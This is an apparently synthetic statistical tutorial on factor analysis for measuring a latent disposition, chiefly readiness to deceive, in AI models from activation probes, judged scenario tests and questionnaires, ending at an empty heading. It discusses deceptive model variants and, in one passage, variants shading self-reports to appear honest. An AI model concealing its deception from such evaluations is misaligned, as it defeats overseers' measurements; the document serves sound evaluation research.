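# Identifying a shared disposition in an AI model from several probes

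## Probes, dispositions and measurement error

A disposition, or trait, of an AI model is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. One example is readiness to deceive, which AI safety researchers would like to measure before a model goes into use. Because nobody can observe a trait directly, researchers use probes, which are procedures that each give a model a score meant to reflect the trait. Some probes use the text the model writes, and others use the numbers inside its network. Every probe's score combines the effect of the trait with measurement error.

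If three probes of deception all give a language model a high score, the model may be deceptive, or the probes may share a flaw. For example, if all three react to blunt wording, an honest but blunt model would also get three high scores. A fourth probe with the same flaw would agree with the others but wouldn't help distinguish the two explanations. Factor analysis, a family of statistical methods that psychologists developed for mental tests, can sometimes distinguish them by examining how the scores vary together across many models. Its success depends on how many probes there are and what their errors have in common.

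### Four kinds of probe

An activation probe is a classifier that takes a model's internal activations as its input. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) records the residual stream (the vector that each layer reads and adds to) at the last token of each response, then fits a logistic regression to tell honest responses from deceptive ones. Training data varies considerably between probes. Of the published probes that *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares, one was trained on true and false statements about cities and translations, and another on honest and deceptive replies. Both serve as lie detectors, though only the second was trained on examples of deception.

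In a judged behavioural test, researchers put a model in a scenario and have a second model rate what the first one does. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), a GPT-4o judge gave each response an alignment score from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted any response below 30 as misaligned.

A model describes itself in a questionnaire, while human ratings come from people who read its output. Contreras (2026) used both in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. The questionnaire had 300 items about habits such as over-refusal, and each of 25 models answered it 30 times. Then 151 people and a panel of three judge models rated samples of the same models' open-ended writing.

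### Scores, loadings and errors

The basic equation of factor analysis with one trait is

score i = loading i × trait + error i,

or in symbols xᵢ = λᵢT + eᵢ. The index i runs over the probes. T is the trait level of whatever gets the scores, which statisticians call the unit. The loading λᵢ measures how strongly probe i responds to the trait. Since nobody can see T, it has no natural scale, and the convention is to give it a variance of 1. If the scores have a variance of 1 as well, the loading equals the correlation between score and trait, and its square is the share of the score's variance that the trait explains. A probe with a loading of 0.7 owes 49% of its variance to the trait.

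Error is everything else in the score, and much of it need not be random. For example, a judge model may consistently mark down terse answers. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that its judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave identical scores in 94% of cases when checked against itself. This rules out large random error in the rating, but not a consistent bias. Similarly, Contreras's questionnaire had very high internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every factor), but its scores correlated only .09 on average with the human ratings.

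Covariance measures how far two scores move together across units: multiply each unit's deviations from the two averages, then average the products. If the errors have nothing to do with the trait, the equation gives

cov(x₁, x₂) = λ₁λ₂ + cov(e₁, e₂).

The first term on the right comes from the trait, and the second comes from flaws the probes share. A researcher observes only the left side, so a correlation of 0.42 may come entirely from the trait, or 0.12 may come from the trait and 0.30 from shared flaws.

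### Identification and precision

Even if the errors are independent, so that the second term is zero, two probes are not enough to determine the loadings. Their correlation of 0.42 implies only that λ₁λ₂ = 0.42. The loadings could be 0.6 and 0.7, or 0.5 and 0.84, and collecting more scores on the same two probes would not show which pair is correct.

This is a failure of identification. A quantity is identified when the model's assumptions and perfect knowledge of the distribution of the scores leave only one possible value for it. Adding units makes the estimated correlation more precise. With 25 units, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.03 to 0.70; with 2,500 units it runs from about 0.39 to 0.45. But this only gives the researcher a more accurate value for the product of the two loadings, not for either loading. Identifying the loadings takes a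 different kind of information, such as another probe (a third with independent errors is enough) or an assumption that the researcher can defend on other grounds.

The distinction matters in practice because the two problems are easy to confuse. In both, the researcher is unsure of the loading and would naturally run more tests. If the loading is not identified, more tests will only narrow the interval around the wrong quantity.

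### What has to vary

Covariances among probe scores cannot reveal a trait of a single fixed model, because the trait does not vary between runs. It adds the same amount to a probe's score on every run, which shifts the average but does not affect the covariances. If a researcher gives one model the same three tests a thousand times, the scores will still vary because the model samples its words at random, but any correlation among them comes from the errors.

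Contreras handled this by weighting each model as one unit, however many times it had answered, and then repeating the factor analysis on the 25 model averages, which contain no variation between runs of one model. The factors hardly changed. A test item can contribute to a factor only if models score differently on it. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a study of 24 models on 37 behaviours, dropped 27 scenarios in which every model had received the same score, though such scenarios may reveal something important about all 24 models together.

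So the researcher must choose what varies, and different models are the obvious choice. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, the first principal component (a close relative of a factor) accounted for 60.2% of the variance, and strategic deception loaded on it at .963. But 24 models is a small sample for 37 behaviours, and it is hard to add more commercial models. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) also began with scores for many models on many alignment evaluations. It reports correlations that suggest common factors, but acknowledges that alignment may turn out to be several related properties or a loose collection.

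Fine-tuned variants of one model are easier to obtain. Researchers already make them to study emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow when a model trains on narrow harmful data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) scores such variants by the probability they assign to a misaligned answer relative to an aligned one, and by a judge's rating of their free-form answers. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that researchers save during training, are even easier to obtain.

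The choice of units also changes the loadings. If a probe's score is the trait plus an error of variance 1, its standardised loading depends on how much the trait varies across the units. Across variants deliberately fine-tuned to differ widely in the trait, with a trait variance of 4, the loading is √(4/5), or 0.89. Across commercial models with similar safety training, where the trait variance might be 0.25, the same probe has a loading of √(0.25/1.25), or 0.45. A loading estimated from fine-tuned variants therefore does not carry over to commercial models.

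### States and traits

The units can also be situations. In *AgentDecept* (2026), researchers fed the transcripts of a Gemini agent to a second model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied probes to the second model's activations. The falsification probe separated the agent's deceptive transcripts from the others with an AUROC of 0.979, meaning that a random deceptive transcript outscored a random other one about 98% of the time. At a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts. These figures measure how well the probe detects deception in a given transcript, not whether this agent is more inclined to deceive than another.

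Psychologists distinguish a stable trait from a passing state. Latent state-trait theory, the standard account of this difference, splits behaviour into a stable part, a part that depends on the situation, and noise. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes this as Y = τ + s(X) + ε, with the terms in that order. The intraclass correlation is the share of variance that lies between units. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports that it is typically between 0.20 and 0.40 for the Big Five personality traits in people, so most of the variation is within a person. If the share for deception in language models were 0.30, behaviour in one situation would be a poor guide to the trait. Averaging over 20 situations would raise the share to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/20) ≈ 0.90, provided the situational parts are independent of one another.

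Averaging one probe over many situations removes temporary effects but keeps lasting ones, including errors, so it cannot distinguish a trait from a habit of answering. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate over 100,000 words on 14 scales, five times per word. Because every model rated every word, they could split the variance into agreement about the word, a constant offset for each model, each model's particular reaction to the word, and noise. The particular reactions accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average. For a trait such as readiness to deceive, the offset would matter most, since a deceptive model should score higher in nearly every situation. Kriegmair and Wulff treat the offset as bias, which is reasonable because a model that simply favours high numbers also has one. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely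 a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes most of the differences between models on a personality inventory to such response habits.

A factor found across situations need not appear across models. For example, suppose three models each go through three situations, and a researcher counts false statements and significant omissions.

| False statements / omissions | Situation 1 | Situation 2 | Situation 3 | Average |
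|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Model B | 4 / 6 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 4 | 5 / 5 |
| Model C | 7 / 9 | 8 / 8 | 9 / 7 | 8 / 8 |

Across the model averages, the counts of outright lies and omissions have a correlation of +1. A factor fitted to those averages loads positively on both counts and looks like readiness to deceive. Within any one model the correlation is −1, because an outright lie makes an omission unnecessary. A factor fitted at this level has loadings of opposite sign and describes whether the model deceives by lying or by omitting. Pooling all nine cells gives a correlation of 0.80, which matches neither level. With four measures, even the number of factors can differ between levels. For example, a trait may raise all four measures across models, while situations shift them in two independent pairs.

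Peter Molenaar made the general argument for psychology in 2004. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) restates it, saying that results about differences between people carry over to variation within a person only if the process is ergodic, and that this applies to the number of factors as well as their loadings. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) gives the two requirements for ergodicity. The process must be stationary, so that its statistical properties stay the same over time, and homogeneous, so that every person has the same distribution, including the same average. The second requirement fails whenever there is a trait, because lasting differences in the trait give the units different averages.

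Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) measured how far the two levels diverge in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*. They gave 101 young adults nine cognitive tasks on about 100 days each. Perceptual speed loaded on the general factor at .27 between persons. In the average within-person structure, it loaded at .55 in the raw data and at −.06 after the researchers removed slow trends such as the effect of practice. For almost all of the tasks, the between-person structure predicted the remaining daily fluctuations no better than the person's own average did.

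Language models are easier to test repeatedly than people. A model with frozen weights doesn't learn from the tests, so practice doesn't affect the results. But the model does change between training checkpoints, and any two scores that drift steadily during training will correlate across checkpoints, whatever they measure.

Measurement invariance, a weaker requirement than ergodicity, means that the equation linking trait to score is the same for all persons and occasions. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014) show in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals* that this can hold even when the trait itself behaves differently from person to person. The one-factor equation requires measurement invariance across its units because it gives each probe a single loading for all of them.

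### The running example

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A team fine-tunes 200 variants of one language model, each on a different mixture of training data, some of which rewards lying. The variants are the units of analysis, and the trait is readiness to deceive. Each variant gets one score from each of four probes, averaged over the same set of situations or items for all 200 variants.

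| Probe | Procedure | True loading (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activation probe, fitted to true and false factual statements | 0.8 |
| 2 | Activation probe, fitted to honest and deceptive replies | 0.7 |
| 3 | Scenario test in which lying pays, rated by a judge model | 0.6 |
| 4 | Questionnaire about the variant's own honesty, scored so that high means deceptive | 0.5 |

The team fits both activation probes once, on the original model, and applies them unchanged to every variant. This assumes that fine-tuning has not altered how deception appears in the activations, which the team would have to check. All scores are standardised. If the errors are independent, the scenario test and the questionnaire correlate at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the two activation probes at 0.56. Independence is more doubtful for the activation probes, because they use the same activations and may well make correlated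 errors. The team does not know the loadings in the last column. It has only 200 rows of four scores, from which it can compute six correlations.

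## How many probes one trait needs

If the probes' errors are uncorrelated, three probes are enough to determine how strongly each responds to a single trait. A fourth lets the researcher test whether one trait can explain the scores. Both results use the model from Spearman (1904), *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, which proposed that one general factor underlies performance on many mental tasks and that abilities specific to each task account for the rest. Replacing tasks with probes and intelligence with readiness to deceive gives the one-factor equation xᵢ = λᵢT + eᵢ.

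### Counting equations and unknowns

A researcher can compute p variances and p(p − 1)/2 covariances from p probes, for a total of p(p + 1)/2 known quantities, or moments. The unknowns are p loadings and p error variances.

The trait's variance does not need to be estimated, because the convention sets it to 1. No data could contradict that choice, since halving every loading and quadrupling the trait's variance leaves every covariance unchanged. The University of Toronto's *Confirmatory Factor Analysis Part Two* (2022), a set of lecture slides, shows that the ratios between loadings, and the share of each score's variance that comes from the trait, are the same whatever the trait's true variance is.

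| Probes | Moments | Unknowns | Moments minus unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Anderson and Rubin (1956), in *Statistical Inference in Factor Analysis*, used this kind of count but warned that it is only a rough criterion. Some of the equations may repeat information in the others, and a solution may require a negative variance, so it is worth solving the equations rather than relying on the count alone.

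The two activation probes in the running example correlate at 0.56. Since the scores are standardised, each probe's squared loading plus its error variance must equal 1, and the product of the two loadings must equal 0.56. Any loading from 0.56 to 1 for probe 1 satisfies these equations. Probe 2 would measure the trait perfectly if probe 1's loading were 0.56, and probe 1 would do so if its own loading were 1. The trait could therefore explain anything from 31% to 100% of the variance of probe 1, and every value in that range fits the data equally well. The team can still conclude that neither loading is below 0.56.

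The scenario test, probe 3, changes this. Write σ₁₂ for the covariance of probes 1 and 2, which for standardised scores is their correlation. Then σ₁₃ = λ₁λ₃ = 0.48 and σ₂₃ = λ₂λ₃ = 0.42. Dividing one by the other cancels λ₃ and gives λ₁/λ₂ = 0.48/0.42, or 8/7. The team already knew the product of λ₁ and λ₂, and now it knows their ratio as well. Multiplying product by ratio gives

λ₁² = σ₁₂σ₁₃ / σ₂₃ = 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64,

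so λ₁ is 0.8. The same formula with the indices exchanged gives λ₂² = 0.49 and λ₃² = 0.36, and subtracting each of these from 1 gives the error variances, 0.36, 0.51 and 0.64. The team has recovered the true loadings without ever observing the trait.

### What a fourth probe can test

Three probes use up all the moments, so there is nothing left over with which to check the model. The questionnaire, with a loading of 0.5, adds the correlations 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Now the team can calculate λ₁² in three ways:

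- from probes 2 and 3: 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64
- from probes 2 and 4: 0.56 × 0.40 / 0.35 = 0.64
- from probes 3 and 4: 0.48 × 0.40 / 0.30 = 0.64

If a single trait with uncorrelated errors produced the scores, the three answers must agree. Clearing the fractions turns this requirement into equalities between products of covariances, which statisticians call tetrads:

σ₁₂σ₃₄ = σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃.

In the example, the products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168, because each is the product of all four loadings. Any two of the three equalities between these products imply the third, so only two are independent, which gives the surplus of 2 in the table. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) credits the tetrad constraint to Spearman's work of 1927.

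In a real sample, the products differ somewhat by chance. In *Algebraic Factor Analysis*, Drton, Sturmfels and Sullivant (2008) divide the difference between two products by its estimated standard error. If the model holds, the ratio's distribution approaches the standard normal as the number of units grows, so a value far from zero counts against the model. They also prove that every equality the one-factor model imposes on the covariances follows from the tetrads. With ten probes, 35 of these equalities are independent.

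A failed tetrad can also give some indication of what is wrong. Suppose the two activation probes measure one trait, the scenario test and the questionnaire measure another, and the two traits correlate at 0.7. Each correlation between a probe in one pair and a probe in the other is then multiplied by 0.7. The products σ₁₃σ₂₄ and σ₁₄σ₂₃ each contain two such correlations, so both fall to 0.082, while σ₁₂σ₃₄ stays at 0.168. The equality between the first two products holds, and the two equalities involving σ₁₂σ₃₄ fail. An error shared by the two activation probes, or by the scenario test and the questionnaire, would make the same two equalities fail. The team would therefore learn how the four probes split into pairs, but not which pair is at fault or why.

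Passing the test does not prove that all four probes measure the same trait. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) points out that all the tetrads also hold when three probes measure one trait and the fourth measures a different one. In the running example, the questionnaire might instead measure a variant's willingness to admit faults. If it loads on that trait at 0.8, and the trait correlates at 0.625 with readiness to deceive, the questionnaire's correlations with the other three probes are exactly those in the example, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. Testing more variants would not distinguish the two cases, which would require further probes or an argument about what the questionnaire asks.

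The fourth probe also has to respond to the trait. If its loading is zero, its correlations with the other probes are zero, so all three products are zero and the tetrads hold even if probes 1 and 2 share a large error. The constraint also assumes a linear relation between trait and score. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* describes this assumption as sometimes overly restrictive. It is least plausible for probes that return only yes or no.

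Three probes can't test the model through an equality, but they can occasionally rule it out. Wermuth and Marchetti (2013), in *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations*, give the example of three tests with correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. These positive correlations can occur together, but the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 3 for the first squared loading. The first test's correlation with the trait would then be about 1.73, which is impossible because no correlation can exceed 1. Statisticians call this a Heywood case. One trait can't explain all three correlations because the first test correlates too strongly with the other two, given how weakly they correlate with each other.

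### What the formula assumes

The three-probe formula depends on the conditions that the University of Toronto's *Parameter Identifiability Rules* lists for a single factor: at least three variables that each depend on the factor, errors independent of the factor and of one another, and one loading whose sign is known.

**At least three loadings must be nonzero.** Anderson and Rubin prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for identifying a one-factor model. If the scenario test did not respond to the trait at all, σ₁₃ and σ₂₃ would both be zero and the formula would give 0/0. The team would be back to two useful probes and a range from 0.56 to 1. If three probes do respond to the trait, adding a fourth that doesn't leaves their loadings identified, and the team can identify the fourth loading as zero.

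**Errors unrelated to the trait.** Suppose the questionnaire has a true loading of 0.7 on readiness to deceive, but more deceptive variants shade their answers more to look honest. If this shading gives the error a covariance of −0.2 with the trait, the formula gives 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. This is the correct correlation between questionnaire and trait, but the team cannot tell from it that a sensitive questionnaire and some concealment produced it. When the errors of several probes depend on the trait in this way, part of that dependence can also appear as a correlation between errors.

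Three probes give six variances and covariances, just enough to estimate the six unknowns if the probes' errors are unrelated to one another. Each error covariance adds an unknown, so even one leaves the loadings without a unique solution.

Loadings of −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6 produce the same three correlations as the positive ones, but they describe the trait in reverse, as readiness to be honest. To choose between the two sets, the team needs to know the direction of only one probe, because the correlations then determine the direction of the others. If someone had accidentally scored the questionnaire so that high meant honest, its correlations with the other probes would be negative and its loading would be −0.5.

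The derivation does not require normally distributed scores, and for covariances the errors need only be uncorrelated, not fully independent. Those stronger assumptions come into play when a researcher wants to use fewer probes.

### Loadings close to zero

A loading of exactly zero is rare, but a small one causes nearly the same problem. If the scenario test's loading were 0.05 instead of 0.6, its true correlations with the activation probes would be 0.04 and 0.035. The formula would still give the correct value, 0.56 × 0.04 / 0.035 = 0.64.

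But the team has only 200 variants, and at that sample size a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.07, twice the true value of the denominator, σ₂₃. Suppose the team observes the true value of σ₁₃, 0.04. If it observes 0.10 for σ₂₃, the first loading comes out as 0.47. If it observes 0.01, the loading is 1.50, which is impossible. If it observes −0.03, the squared loading is negative and there is no solution. All three values of σ₂₃ are within one standard error of the true value, 0.035.

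With the original loading of 0.6, the denominator is 0.42 and its standard error is about 0.06. Lowering or raising the denominator by one standard error, with the other correlations fixed, gives a first loading of 0.86 or 0.75, which is imprecise but usable.

Kenny (2012), in *Identification*, distinguishes models that are identified in principle from those that are also identified empirically. His rule of thumb for three probes is that each of the three correlations should be statistically significant and their product positive. Researchers can check this before fitting a model. The rule would probably exclude some probes of language models, such as Contreras's questionnaire, whose scores had almost no correlation with the human ratings. Adding a questionnaire that is so weakly related to two other probes gives the required three, but the data may still not determine any loadings.

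When an estimated loading exceeds 1, the cause may be a weak probe, a small sample or an incorrect model. *Single Latent Variable Model* (Kenny, 2011) lists three responses: revise the model, constrain the estimate to stay in range, or fix the loading at 1. Constraining the estimate hides the impossible value but doesn't correct the problem that produced it. A team that sees a loading of exactly 1.00 in a results table should check whether the software set that value instead of estimating it freely.

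### When two probes are enough

Two probes fall one equation short, and an extra assumption can make up for it. There are several to choose from.

The simplest assumption is that the two loadings are equal. Then λ² = 0.56 and both activation probes have a loading of 0.75. In the running example the true loadings are 0.8 and 0.7, so both estimates are slightly wrong, and the team could not detect this from the correlation. The assumption has a long history. According to the Personality Project, an online resource on personality psychology, Spearman also introduced parallel tests, which are interchangeable versions of one test, to measure reliability. Two random halves of a questionnaire may well have equal loadings, but they are also likely to share errors, because the same model answers similar questions in the same format. There is little reason to expect equal loadings from probes different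 enough to have separate errors, such as a questionnaire and an activation probe.

Another option is to use an outside variable. Under Kenny's rule, two probes are enough for a trait if both correlate with a measure of something else and the error in that measure is unrelated to the errors of the two probes. In the running example, the team could use the share of each variant's training examples that rewarded lying, which it knows exactly. If that share correlates at 0.6 with readiness to deceive, it correlates at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 with probe 1 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with probe 2. These match the correlations from the scenario test, so the same formula gives the same loadings.

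The share of lying examples is a cause of the trait rather than a measure of it in the usual sense, but the algebra is the same in both cases. The share must be related to the probe scores only through the trait, which is a strong requirement. If examples that reward lying also happen to be shorter, variants trained on many of them may write tersely, and if terseness affects both activation probes, part of each correlation will come from terseness rather than the trait. Two probes and one outside variable provide no surplus moments for testing this assumption, so the team would have to defend it by examining the data mixture, for instance by matching the length and style of the honest and dishonest examples.

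A third kind of information comes from the shape of the distribution. A normal distribution is completely determined by its means, variances and covariances, so if the trait and errors are all normal, the shape adds nothing further. A skewed trait also affects the third moments of the measurements. Olav Reiersøl showed in 1950 that, with normally distributed errors, two measurements identify the ratio of their loadings if the trait is not normal.

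One can see how this works with averages of three scores multiplied together. Suppose readiness to deceive is skewed, with most variants fairly honest and a few extremely deceptive, so that the average of T³ is 1 and not 0. If the errors are independent of the trait and of each other, then

average of x₁²x₂ = λ₁²λ₂ = 0.64 × 0.7 = 0.448,

average of x₁x₂² = λ₁λ₂² = 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.392.

Their ratio is 8/7, which is λ₁/λ₂ again. Combined with the known product of 0.56, it gives loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 from two probes alone. *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (Hu, 2025) uses the same kind of third-order average to identify loadings on several traits at once, with three sets of measurements. Once the ratio of two loadings is known, the paper applies a result by Ignacy Kotlarski that recovers the trait's whole distribution from the joint distribution of two measurements with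 independent errors. A team could then learn, for example, whether its variants form a continuum or a large honest group with a small deceptive one.

The method requires stronger assumptions about the errors than zero correlation. If probe 1 is noisier for deceptive variants than for honest ones, the average of x₁²x₂ picks up an extra term and the ratio is wrong. If the trait is symmetric, both averages are zero and the ratio is undefined. If the trait is only slightly skewed, the ratio is as unstable as the formula with a weak third probe. Skewed scores don't guarantee a skewed trait, because a judge's scale that stops at 0 can produce skewness by itself when all the honest variants pile up there.

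Of these assumptions, the outside variable seems the most promising for fine-tuned models, since researchers control the training data and can design it for this purpose. For commercial models whose training data is secret, a third probe is probably easier to justify.

### Several traits at once

Probes often respond to more than one trait. An activation probe fitted to false statements might also react to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, since a sycophantic model affirms false things too. With m traits each probe has m loadings, and the equation becomes

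xᵢ = λᵢ₁T₁ + λᵢ₂T₂ + … + λᵢₘTₘ + eᵢ.

For uncorrelated traits, Anderson and Rubin subtract the unknowns from the moments as before and get a surplus of ((p − m)² − p − m)/2. Requiring that this is not negative gives

m ≤ (2p + 1 − √(8p + 1)) / 2,

a limit that *On the identifiability of Bayesian factor analytic models* (2020) credits to Walter Ledermann's work of 1937. For four probes the right-hand side is 1.6, so they support only one trait. Five probes support two traits, six support three, and ten support six.

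The Ledermann bound comes from counting moments and unknowns, which does not guarantee a unique solution. *Matching Criterion for Identifiability in Sparse Factor Analysis* (Sturma, Kranzlmüller and colleagues, 2025) reviews what is known about the bound. The error variances are unique for almost all values of the loadings when the number of traits is strictly below the bound, but may not be when it equals the bound. For example, six probes and three traits give 21 moments for 21 unknowns, yet almost every set of covariances that three traits can produce fits two different sets of error variances.

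"Almost all" also has exceptions that matter in practice. *When it counts* (Frühwirth-Schnatter, Hosszejni and Lopes, 2023) considers five probes, three of which respond only to one trait and two only to another, uncorrelated trait. The bound allows two traits for five probes. But the surplus equations all concern the other three probes, and a single covariance provides the only information about the second trait's two loadings. Those loadings are therefore no better identified than those of the two activation probes on their own.

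Anderson and Rubin's row-deletion condition detects this case. It applies to a table of loadings with a row for each probe and a column for each of the m traits. After any one row is deleted, the remaining rows must contain two non-overlapping groups of m rows, each linearly independent. Roughly, for every probe, there must be two separate sets of other probes that can each be used to tell all the traits apart. If this holds, the error variances are identified.

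For one trait, a linearly independent group is a single row with a non-zero loading. Two such rows must remain after any row is deleted, so the condition requires three, which is the three-probe rule. With m traits, it requires at least 2m + 1 probes. In the five-probe example, deleting one of the second trait's two probes leaves only one that responds to that trait. The condition fails because that probe cannot be in both groups. Adding a sixth probe that responds to the second trait makes the condition hold. Anderson and Rubin prove that the condition is both necessary and sufficient for one or two traits. For more traits, it is sufficient but not necessary.

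### Rotation and pure probes

A researcher who has identified the error variances knows how much of each score comes from all the traits together, but not how much comes from each trait. Suppose the team adds three sycophancy probes to its first three deception probes, and the two traits are uncorrelated. The table gives two descriptions of the six probes. Factor A is the sum of the two traits and factor B is deception minus sycophancy, each divided by √2 to keep its variance at 1.

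| Probe | Deception | Sycophancy | Factor A | Factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Deception 2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Deception 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Sycophancy 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
| Sycophancy 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.49 | −0.49 |
| Sycophancy 3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.42 | −0.42 |

The covariance of two probes is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For the first deception probe and the first sycophancy probe, the trait columns give 0.8 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0, and the factor columns give 0.57 × 0.57 − 0.57 × 0.57 = 0. Apart from rounding, the two sets of columns give the same covariance for every pair of probes. The trait columns describe variants with two unrelated faults, while the factor columns describe variants with a general tendency to misbehave, plus a preference for lying over flattery or the reverse. A team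 would draw quite different conclusions from these descriptions, but could not use the covariances to choose between them.

Statisticians call the problem rotation because the factors can be drawn as axes, and turning the axes through any angle does not move the probes. The problem does not arise with one trait, where only the factor's sign is undetermined.

Fixing the axes requires information about particular probes. Anderson and Rubin show that the axes can no longer turn freely if a researcher knows in advance that certain loadings are zero. A convenient way to supply enough zeros is to have one pure probe for each trait, which responds to that trait and none of the others. The axes for deception and sycophancy must then be placed so that the pure deception probe has no loading on sycophancy and the pure sycophancy probe has none on deception. This also works for correlated traits, which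 is important because there is little reason to expect the traits to be unrelated. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability and Inference for Generalized Latent Factor Models*, recall a remark by Louis Thurstone, a pioneer of factor analysis, that nobody requires height and weight to be uncorrelated either. Allowing correlation requires more constraints. K traits need at least K² constraints, so two traits need four: two variances fixed at 1 and two loadings fixed at zero.

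Thurstone searched all rotations for a "simple structure", one with many zero loadings, and software still does something similar by default. This is a reasonable way to explore data, but it returns the simplest available pattern whether or not any probe is pure. Knowing in advance which loadings are zero is better, if that knowledge is correct. According to the University of Toronto slides, it is "unbelievable most of the time" that each variable depends on only one factor.

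Wrongly fixing one probe's loading at zero distorts every loading in the table. Suppose deception and sycophancy are uncorrelated, and the team fixes the rotation by assuming that its first deception probe is pure, when that probe actually loads on sycophancy at 0.2. Setting this loading to zero rotates the axes by 14 degrees. A pure sycophancy probe with a loading of 0.7 then appears to load on deception at 0.17, and a pure deception probe with a loading of 0.7 appears to load on sycophancy at −0.17.

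Under the University of Toronto rules, two pure probes per trait can be enough if the traits are correlated and the errors are independent. Each sycophancy probe then serves as the outside variable for the two deception probes, as in Kenny's rule. The four probes give 10 moments for 9 unknowns: four loadings, four error variances and the correlation between the traits. The one remaining equality is σ₁₃σ₂₄ = σ₁₄σ₂₃, the tetrad that still held when two pairs of probes measured different traits. As the correlation between the traits approaches zero, the estimates become unstable, as they do with a weak third probe.

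Three pure probes for each of two correlated traits give 21 moments and 13 unknowns, a surplus of 8. This design assumes six zero loadings, but only two are needed to keep the axes from rotating, so the data can contradict the other four. A team with three probes per trait can therefore test whether a probe it believed to be pure also responds to the other trait. With only one per trait, it would have to assume purity.

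## Probes that return yes or no

The formulas for three and four probes use numerical scores, but many probes only flag a variant as deceptive or clear it. Without true labels for the variants, the team can't count each probe's mistakes directly and has to infer them from how often the probes agree. Which method it should use depends on whether the trait itself is yes-or-no or a matter of degree.

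### A trait that is present or absent

Suppose every variant is either deceptive (D = 1) or honest (D = 0). The prevalence π is the share of variants that are deceptive. A probe's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive variants it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest variants it flags. The difference J = TPR − FPR is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that flags both groups at the same rate.

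If a flag counts as 1 and a clearance as 0, the verdict of probe i is

xᵢ = FPRᵢ + JᵢD + eᵢ,

where the error averages zero within each group. Apart from the constant, this is the one-factor equation with J as the loading. D has a variance of π(1 − π), so if the probes err independently within each group,

cov(x₁, x₂) = π(1 − π)J₁J₂.

The covariances again depend on products of loadings, and their ratios give the ratios between the J values. But the team can no longer set the trait's variance to 1, because D only takes the values 0 and 1. The prevalence is therefore an extra unknown, which the team can find from the third central moment, the average product of the three verdicts' deviations from their means. The average of (D − π)³ is π(1 − π)(1 − 2π), so this moment is

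π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)J₁J₂J₃.

Take three probes with invented error rates and a prevalence of 0.2:

| Probe | TPR | FPR | J | Share of variants flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation probe | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 2. Scenario test | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 3. Questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Since π(1 − π) is 0.16, the covariances are 0.0672 for probes 1 and 2, 0.056 for probes 1 and 3, and 0.048 for probes 2 and 3. The third moment is 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.02016. The team can observe these four numbers without any labels. To work back to π, it divides the third moment by the square root of the product of the covariances, which cancels the J values:

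V = 0.02016 / 0.01344 = (1 − 2π) / √(π(1 − π)) = 1.5.

Solving for the prevalence gives π = ½(1 − V/√(V² + 4)) = ½(1 − 1.5/2.5) = 0.2. Dividing the three-probe formula by π(1 − π) = 0.16 gives J₁² = 0.0672 × 0.056 / (0.048 × 0.16) = 0.49, so J₁ is 0.7. The activation probe flags 24% of all variants, so its false-positive rate is 0.24 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.10 and its true-positive rate is 0.10 + 0.7 = 0.80.

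Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived equivalent formulas for medical tests. They found it intriguing that the prevalence depends only on V, regardless of how often each test is positive, and had no intuitive explanation. One explanation is that V equals the skewness of D, and the skewness of a yes/no variable depends only on its prevalence.

Estimates of third moments are imprecise in small samples. With 200 variants, the standard error of the third moment here is about 0.008. Raising or lowering the third moment by that amount, with the covariances fixed, changes the estimated prevalence to 0.14 or 0.29.

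### Seven equations and a mirror image

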